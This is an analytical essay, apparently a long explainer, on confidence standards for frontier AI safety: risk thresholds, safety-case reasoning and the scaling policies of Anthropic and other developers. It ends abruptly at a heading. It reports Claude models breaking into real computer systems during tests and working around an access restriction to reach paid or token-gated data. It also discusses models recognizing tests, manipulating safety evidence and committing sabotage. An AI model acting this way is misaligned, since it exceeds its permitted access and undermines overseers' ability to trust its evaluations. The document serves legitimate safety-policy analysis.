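# Proposed confidence standards for frontier AI: from reasonable assurance to quantitative guarantees

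## What a confidence standard for frontier AI specifies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems companies build on them. Researchers and governments worry that such models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or that a future model could escape its operators' control. A confidence standard sets out what someone must show about an AI system's safety before a company trains or releases it, and how much confidence that evidence must give whoever judges it. Developers have written such standards into their policies, and legislators have written them into bills. Researchers have proposed stricter ones, some of which require mathematical proof.

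In older industries such as car electronics and aircraft software, published standards specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found no equivalent for frontier AI, which left each developer to decide for itself how much was enough. A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still found no stable scientific consensus, and most of the AI-specific standards it reviewed predated general-purpose models.

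Failure statistics are also missing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that past incidents supply little data, so risk estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement, which work poorly for rare and very large events. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson accepts that experts' figures for an AI catastrophe are best guesses. He argues that governments should act anyway, as they have on pandemics and climate change, and disagrees with critics who think the state should not restrict people based on such guesses. Even if he is right that governments should act, nobody can yet calculate from records the number that a quantitative rule would require.

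There is also a conflict of interest, because the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit the looseness of risk estimation to get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

### The parts of a standard, in one invented case

Suppose a company called Northlake has trained a model called Heron and wants to sell access to it. Some of its testers fear that Heron could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen. Northlake sends a regulator a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. (Safety cases were formalized in the United Kingdom, and according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.) Northlake's safety case ends with the single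 claim that there is less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that releasing Heron will cause, within twelve months, a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

Much depends on the wording of that claim. Twelve months fits a company's business calendar, but Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so Northlake's claim could be true and still leave out the attack that its testers fear. The word "cause" is also ambiguous, because attackers exist without Heron. For a danger of that kind, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase in risk that the model brings, and the size of that increase depends on the baseline. If Northlake includes its competitors' coming models in the baseline, Heron adds little risk. Each competitor can reason in the same way, and then every company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the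 others to. The claim also covers only one release. Thirty releases a year across the industry, each with a risk of 1 in 100,000, would add up to a risk of about 3 in 10,000.

The 1 in 100,000 figure is a risk threshold, a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. *Affirmative safety* (2024) uses the same figure as an example for AI-enabled biological weapons. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example for catastrophes, such as those causing thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They advise stricter limits for worse outcomes. Both figures are placeholders, unlike the numerical limits that regulators set for aircraft and nuclear plants.

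Frontier developers have mostly relied on capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. These thresholds are attractive because testers can measure ability more reliably than risk. But ability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how well society could respond. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds until risk estimates improve.

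Besides a limit, the regulator needs to specify the confidence required, which is how sure it must be that Heron meets the limit.

Suppose the evidence is unclear. Heron fails some of the laboratory-planning tests and passes others, and the testers disagree about what the passes mean. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, because that party loses if the evidence is insufficient. Northlake cannot release Heron if it bears the burden, but it may do so on the same evidence if the regulator has to prove danger. Under the principle of affirmative safety, a developer must show that its risks are below a limit, and a lack of proven danger is not enough. The paper *Affirmative safety* gives the developer this burden and has the regulator choose the limits.

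Someone must also judge whether the developer has met the standard. Clymer and colleagues envision an outside evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, and suggest that it review a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's case for it. Often the developer makes this judgment itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which puts a model in the critical tier "if we assess that it would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario".

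Independence does not guarantee understanding, though. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe that a good safety case used to be enough evidence that its writers understood the system. They think this is no longer safe to assume, because release decisions are made under time pressure and AI tools draft documents. They want whoever makes the release decision to show that they can explain, predict and challenge the argument. They have designed tests for this, but nobody has taken them yet.

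Finally, a standard needs a consequence for failure, because without one it only requires a report. Northlake might have to add safeguards and estimate the risk again, run deeper tests with outside evaluators, or get the regulator's permission to proceed. Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors keep checking after release and revoke the certification if new evidence undermines the safety case.

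### A limit on risk and confidence that the limit holds

Northlake's claim includes a probability, 1 in 100,000. How strongly the regulator believes the claim is a separate probability, and the two are easy to confuse. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecast in their 2025 paper on safety cases. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and such predictions have failed one time in twenty. The resulting 95 percent describes how reliable these predictions are and is not part of the forecast itself.

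A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. Northlake could claim that Heron adds no biological risk at all, which the regulator might only half believe, or it could make the weaker claim about 1 in 100,000 and defend it better. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, allows both forms. The claim may include the number, or it may be absolute, with confidence given as a separate estimate of the chance that it is true.

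Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how the two probabilities combine. A scientific report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they argued, really gives the chance of the disaster on condition that the report's own argument is sound. The argument may contain a flaw, and the reader has to allow for that:

P(harm) = c·p₀ + (1 − c)·p₁

Here c is the probability that the safety argument is sound, p₀ is the risk if it is sound, and p₁ is the risk if it is not. Say that the regulator finds Northlake's argument very good and gives it a 99 percent chance of being sound, so that c = 0.99. If it is sound, the risk is the claimed 1 in 100,000. If it is not, the regulator puts the risk at 1 in 100. Then

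P(harm) = 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000099 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.00011

or about 1.1 in 10,000. That is eleven times the claimed limit, and about 91 percent of it comes from doubt about the argument. Changing one input at a time shows where the regulator's effort would pay:

| Case | c | p₀ | p₁ | Total risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.99 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 11 |
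| Northlake claims zero risk | 0.99 | 0 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Better-supported argument | 0.999 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Milder consequences if the argument fails | 0.99 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Worst case if the argument fails | 0.99 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1,001 |

If Northlake claimed a lower risk, the total would barely change, whereas a tenfold cut in the doubt about its argument would remove most of the excess. This doubt matters more as the claimed risk shrinks. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a claimed risk of one in a billion rises to just over one in a million once the reader allows a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to the courts, where a judge may have to weigh a physicist's statement that the chance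 of a disaster is below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nearly all the risk in such a case comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong.

The error rates that Ord and colleagues collected suggest that a 1 percent chance of a flaw is not too pessimistic, though they come from fields far from AI. One statistical model of biomedical publishing implied that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones get, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription. Many of those errors presumably didn't change the conclusions. Still, Northlake's argument rests on a much younger science, so a 99 percent chance that it has no flaw looks generous.

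Ord and colleagues distinguish failures in an argument's background theory, its model of the particular problem and its calculations. For Heron, the theory might be an account of how novices acquire laboratory skills. The model would include assumptions about how many people will try to misuse Heron and for how long. A calculation error could be a mistake in scoring the tests, and checking the calculations more carefully would not correct a wrong assumption about the attackers.

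When p₀ is extremely small, doubt about the argument raises the total, because almost any other value is larger than p₀. This answers the objection that extra uncertainty could as easily lower the estimate, which is true in general. Another objection is that the exercise is hopeless because no argument is free of doubt. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If Northlake had two independent arguments for its claim, each with a 99 percent chance of being sound, the chance that both were unsound would be 1 in 10,000, and with p₁ unchanged the total would fall to about 1.1 in 100,000. However, two arguments are unlikely to be independent if they come from the same staff and rely on the same tests.

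The weakest input is p₁, because the regulator has to guess how likely an attack is if its best analysis is wrong. In *Confidence*, a study of software safety, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) avoided this guess by assuming that the system is certain to fail if the safety claim is wrong. They showed that if an expert has doubt x that a system's chance of failure on demand is below y, the expert's overall probability of failure is at most x + y − xy. This is the same formula with p₁ set to 1. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 by claiming 1 in 10,000, the expert needs 99.91 percent confidence in the claim. For Northlake's limit of 1 in 100,000, the confidence has to exceed 99.999 percent, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that real experts would express such confidence or be believed if they did. The assumption is harsh for Heron, since a flaw in Northlake's reasoning would hardly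 make an attack certain, but a regulator that rejects it has to defend a smaller p₁.

British safety regulation has long used the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted a companion principle that people should be as confident as reasonably practicable that a claim is true. When they wrote, regulators had not adopted it.

### What the common phrases mean

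Most proposals use a phrase instead of stating c or p₀. Reasonable care, the negligence standard, means taking the precautions that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. A court applying it looks at conduct, so Northlake could meet it and still have released a dangerous model. Reasonable assurance, a phrase used in nuclear licensing, auditing and drafts of California's bill SB 1047, means a high but not absolute level of confidence. High confidence means a strong belief that the claim is true, and unless a proposal attaches a number, the judge decides how strong that belief must be.

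A quantitative guarantee is a number that bounds the probability of a harm, together with a reason to believe the number. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification under stated assumptions.

Each of these phrases fixes only some of the parts of a standard, so they have no obvious order from reasonable care up to proof. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues for a "reasonable AI developer" standard, which would hold developers to the conduct of a prudent expert in the field. It cites the duty of tugboat operators to monitor weather warnings once radio receivers were available, whatever the custom of their trade. By that reasoning, a court could find Northlake careless for skipping a test that none of its competitors runs. A numerical limit of 1 in 100 would be far easier for Northlake to meet if the company certified it by itself, from its own employees'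 guesses, than a "high confidence" standard judged by a sceptical regulator with the power to refuse.

Proof can also be an undemanding standard if the specification is narrow. *Affirmative safety* reports that most work on formally verifying the behaviour of AI models tries to prove that a model's output stays the same when its input changes slightly, and that few formal guarantees of any safety property existed for frontier systems when it was published. The formula would still apply to a proof about Heron, which would set p₀ to zero for the harms that its specification rules out. If the regulator were 99 percent sure that the specification and assumptions fit the real world, and kept p₁ at 1 in 100, the risk would still be 1 in 10,000, ten times Northlake's limit.

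## Anthropic: from capability-triggered safeguards to published risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. No company had issued such a framework before. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, and the latest, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

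Until February 2026, the policy rested on a pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels", but it did not quantify "acceptable". In practice, Anthropic used capability thresholds, each tied to a set of safeguards that it calls an AI Safety Level (ASL). It therefore had to show either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough for a model above it.

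### Showing that a model is below a threshold

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on tests that the company specified in advance. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), testers were to spend 1 percent of compute on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, and to keep a 6× buffer between current models and the dangerous level.

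A year later Anthropic reviewed how well it had complied. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, and the tests in one domain did not explicitly aim to establish the 6× buffer. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, but it also admitted that its techniques could not make confident predictions about the kind of buffer the first version required.

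Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped the fixed tests and required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve them beforehand. The new requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, as *Affirmative safety* recommends. Under version 2.0, though, the developer also decides whether it has met that burden, and "sufficiently far" gives outsiders little to check the decision against.

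Anthropic likewise replaced its detailed lists of required safeguards with descriptions of the outcome the safeguards had to achieve. Before a general release at the ASL-3 level, they had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Access controls and monitoring could suffice for internal use and trusted customers. Anthropic also began writing Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports for its decision makers. It brought in internal critics and outside experts, and widened the duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

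### When a capability cannot be ruled out

When test results are as mixed as Heron's, Anthropic may be unable either to rule out a dangerous capability or to show that the model has it. If the rule requires Anthropic to show that the capability is absent, it must then apply the stronger safeguards.

The two errors are treated differently because they have different consequences. Unnecessary safeguards block legitimate work, while a wrong all-clear could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an October 2026 reply to a critic that the filters on biological topics stop so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and that some competitors advertise their models as more permissive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

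Anthropic first acted on this reasoning in May 2025, when it put its ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without having settled whether the model needed them. It was similarly cautious in September 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the model before it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that its newest model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one.

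Version 2 had a threshold for automated AI research called AI R&D-4. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case about misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as though the model had crossed the threshold.

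A company that cannot rule the capability out can easily write a report early or switch on safeguards that already exist. If the next safeguards do not exist yet, the same rule would require the company to stop, which is a much greater burden. Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic removed the unconditional duty to stop.

### What version 3.0 requires

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and separately what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

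The confidence standard in those recommendations is that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" for safety. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the model. For misaligned systems that a company relies on heavily, the developer should show that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

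Anthropic does not define "strong". It comes closest to specifying a level of confidence for the automated research threshold, where AI systems might themselves produce much of the evidence about their safety. At that threshold, it asks for "very high evidentiary standards" and wants the analysis to consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. The company concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

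Two kinds of document are new. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress against them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers what the models can do, who or what might cause harm with them, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. The company promises to acknowledge a risk that is large in absolute terms even if its own models add little to the risk from competitors' models. This partly addresses the baseline problem that Koessler and colleagues raised.

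The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and how to act on it. They then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the Board and the Trust must approve the decision.

A Risk Report must get outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully check its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether those conditions are met. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust can also demand a review.

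A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated research. This happens if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power grows 9× in a baseline year, so doubling the speed would mean growth of 81× in a year.

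Version 3.4 settled a disputed case, in which AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a level pace gives no strong reason to expect that. The choice is defensible, but it means a company could automate much of its research without triggering the rules for highly capable models.

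### The end of the unconditional pledge

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

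What remains of the pledge depends on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
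| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies. Under the old pledge, doubt about whether the safeguards were adequate was a reason to stop. Under the new one, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies, so doubt about them leaves it free to continue. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may still pause voluntarily, and the company writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases.

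Critics objected both to the broken promise and to the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many people had relied on the earlier commitments in making important decisions. He called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and argued that everything depends on trusting Anthropic, since it can change the contents whenever it likes. He also cited Peter Wildeford's view that voluntary self-governance will largely have failed if Anthropic does not follow its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it is ahead.

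GovAI, by contrast, narrowly favoured the changes. It thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not honour in practice. Its final verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

The argument resumed in October 2026, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned commitment and Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill among the company's failings. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei pointed to costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, such as withholding its Mythos-class models from general release from February until June. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the policy changes by saying that Anthropic needed flexibility.

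The critics are right about what the document now requires, because no test result could by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's argument depends on whether the company would have kept the old pledge under pressure, and the company withdrew it before anyone could find out. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic sometimes makes large sacrifices for safety, but outsiders have to predict its executives' judgment to know when it will do so again.

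### From "very low" to "low"

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Two months earlier, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on a rating of "very low".

Anthropic took both ratings from assessments of earlier models. It reasoned in July that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated "very low", and showed no new concerning alignment properties. The full wording, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 5*, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". For Opus 5.5, Anthropic referred readers to its August *Risk Report* (2026), which describes its models as of 15 July.

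Anthropic changed the rating in its Risk Report of 14 August, five weeks before Opus 5.5 came out, though it acknowledged there that the existing evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It had released Opus 5 on 24 July and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. In the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card of 1 September, the company attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

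The incidents reduced the probability that the safety argument is sound, which is c in Ord and colleagues' formula. One of the main models in the August report was Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had therefore raised its risk estimate for an unchanged model because it had become less sure of its reasoning.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an outside partner built the tests. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, which is normal for such tests. Claude was told it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. This makes the break-ins weaker evidence of bad intent, since a model that believed its instructions would have thought its targets were simulated.

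The search for incidents is more troubling for anyone relying on the rating. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. A set of transcripts it had missed contained a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The wider search is reassuring about the number of such cases, although it relied on one of the company's own models to recognize misconduct by the others.

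In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

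### The argument behind the rating

The misalignment section of the August Risk Report has eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing, and that the misbehaviour it knows about would cause little expected harm. It then considers undiscovered misalignment, which might appear only in particular circumstances or in everything a model does. Other claims cover the chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, the risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model, and whether the company has considered enough ways things could go wrong.

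Anthropic calls severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment "very unlikely". It supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes built to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. None of the four alone supports a rating stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that did so could distort several of the four lines of evidence at once.

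When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, it wrote that they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Yet the main claims of this argument are in words, and neither the policy nor the summaries of the September cards attach a probability to "low". Two careful readers could therefore accept every claim and still disagree about the risk. Suppose each of them treats three of the claims as independent barriers to a catastrophe and supplies numbers of their own:

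| Claim | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Strong covert capabilities are "unlikely" | 10% | 20% |
| Undiscovered pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | 2% | 5% |
| Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work, so they fail in | 40% | 45% |
| Resulting risk from this path | 0.08% | 0.45% |

These numbers are all invented. But although both readers interpret the words reasonably, the first reader's figure is just under the 0.1 percent that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example limit for catastrophes, and the second's is more than four times that limit.

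### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In that report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted a similar rating for Opus 4.6 in March, although it considered several of the supporting claims weak. The review relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. The January break-in by an early version of the model happened during testing, not public use, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

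METR was less satisfied with the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the change to "low" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, which its own rules for a full external review would not permit. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request. Mowshowitz summed up METR's verdict in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low." His earlier post, *Anthropic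 Risk Report*, highlighted some of the mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in August, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

METR had much better access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

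## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers: the wording of their commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Anthropic and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from its models would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately mitigated them. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the companies agreed to have published frameworks explaining how they would do this.

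OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments that a revision was coming, and it released the revision two months after the summit. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also had frameworks by then, and xAI had a draft.

It is harder to say whether the companies set intolerable levels of risk. The Seoul text let them define thresholds by a model's capabilities as well as by estimates of risk, and most chose capabilities. A company can therefore meet the wording of the commitment by describing a dangerous capability and the safeguards it requires, without saying how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies, all of which set conditions for halting if the safeguards were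 insufficient. Much therefore depended on who decided what was sufficient.

### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In each area, it describes two levels of ability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a novel pathogen as bad as the worst known ones.

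OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not worked out those development safeguards when it wrote the framework, so the rule for all three areas was to "halt further development" until it had.

Under the standard "sufficiently minimize", "minimize" means making a risk as small as possible, but "sufficiently" allows the company to stop earlier, at a point that the framework does not define as a probability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The framework lists kinds of safeguards and ways of testing them, so OpenAI's staff know what evidence to collect, but it does not specify how good the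 results must be. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI is more precise about the baseline problem that Koessler and colleagues raised. For the High biological threshold, it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so competitors' newer models can't make OpenAI's own model look harmless. However, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* pointed out, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

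In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, though it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its test is whether the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI says in the document that it estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, but the thresholds it publishes describe what a model can do.

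The document is clearer about how OpenAI handles uncertainty. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. OpenAI must record why it considers a risk acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, a list that could be useful to an outside reviewer.

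### Who says "high confidence"

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels and sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may be approaching one. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the 2025 wording, which sends the response plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as the company's own safety councils. If a model has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before launching it externally. When it revised the framework in September 2025, the company described this review as demonstrating that risks had been reduced to "manageable levels". Google DeepMind therefore asked for a structured argument earlier than OpenAI did, but its own governance bodies decide what is manageable.

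Meta's framework of February 2025 starts with catastrophic outcomes and identifies the abilities that would make them possible. It rates a model as critical if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta promised to stop developing any critical model, and to withhold a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate. Microsoft's framework of the same month also grades models by risk, from low to critical, and the company promised to pause if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate.

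None of these four companies made "high confidence" its test for releasing a model in those documents. Neither did xAI, whose approach differs enough to need separate treatment. The phrase is common in discussions of AI safety, but developers have rarely agreed to follow it as a rule. Anthropic's "strong argument", which applies to the claim that catastrophic risk is contained, is a fairly close equivalent.

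OpenAI's rule for dangerous capabilities it cannot rule out works like Anthropic's and is another near equivalent, but it covers only what the model can do. Once OpenAI accepts that a dangerous capability is present, it has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and its only standard for that is "sufficiently minimize". Even for capabilities, someone has to decide how much doubt counts, since no test can rule one out completely.

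### xAI's limits on test scores

Elon Musk's xAI does state numbers. Under its August 2025 framework, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries (requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for weapons) and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

Numbers like these have a real advantage over "acceptable" or "manageable", because someone with the same questions and access to the model can repeat the test and see whether xAI passed. They do not limit the probability of harm, though. A very simple model of misuse shows what is missing:

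expected catastrophes per year = N × a × h

N is the number of serious attempts at misuse, a is the share of them in which the model gives the requested help, and h is the probability that this help leads to a catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise. The xAI limit restricts only a, as measured on xAI's own test questions.

Suppose that a is 5 percent for two models. If the first faces 100 attempts a year and its help leads to a catastrophe one time in a million (h), the expected number of catastrophes is 0.000005 a year. If the second is much more capable, with 10,000 attempts a year and an h of one in a thousand, the expected number is 0.5 a year. A weak model could even fail the test and be harmless, because its answers would contain nothing dangerous.

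Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a person who made 20 attempts would have about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent. A company may ban an account after the third try, which lowers the attacker's chances, but a trick that defeats the safeguards once will often keep working and can spread to other users.

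The MASK limit is even further from a limit on harm. A model can pass while being dishonest in almost half of the test's cases, and nobody has a reliable way to convert that rate into the probability that the model deceives its operators about something that matters.

### "Cannot rule out": GPT-6 Astra

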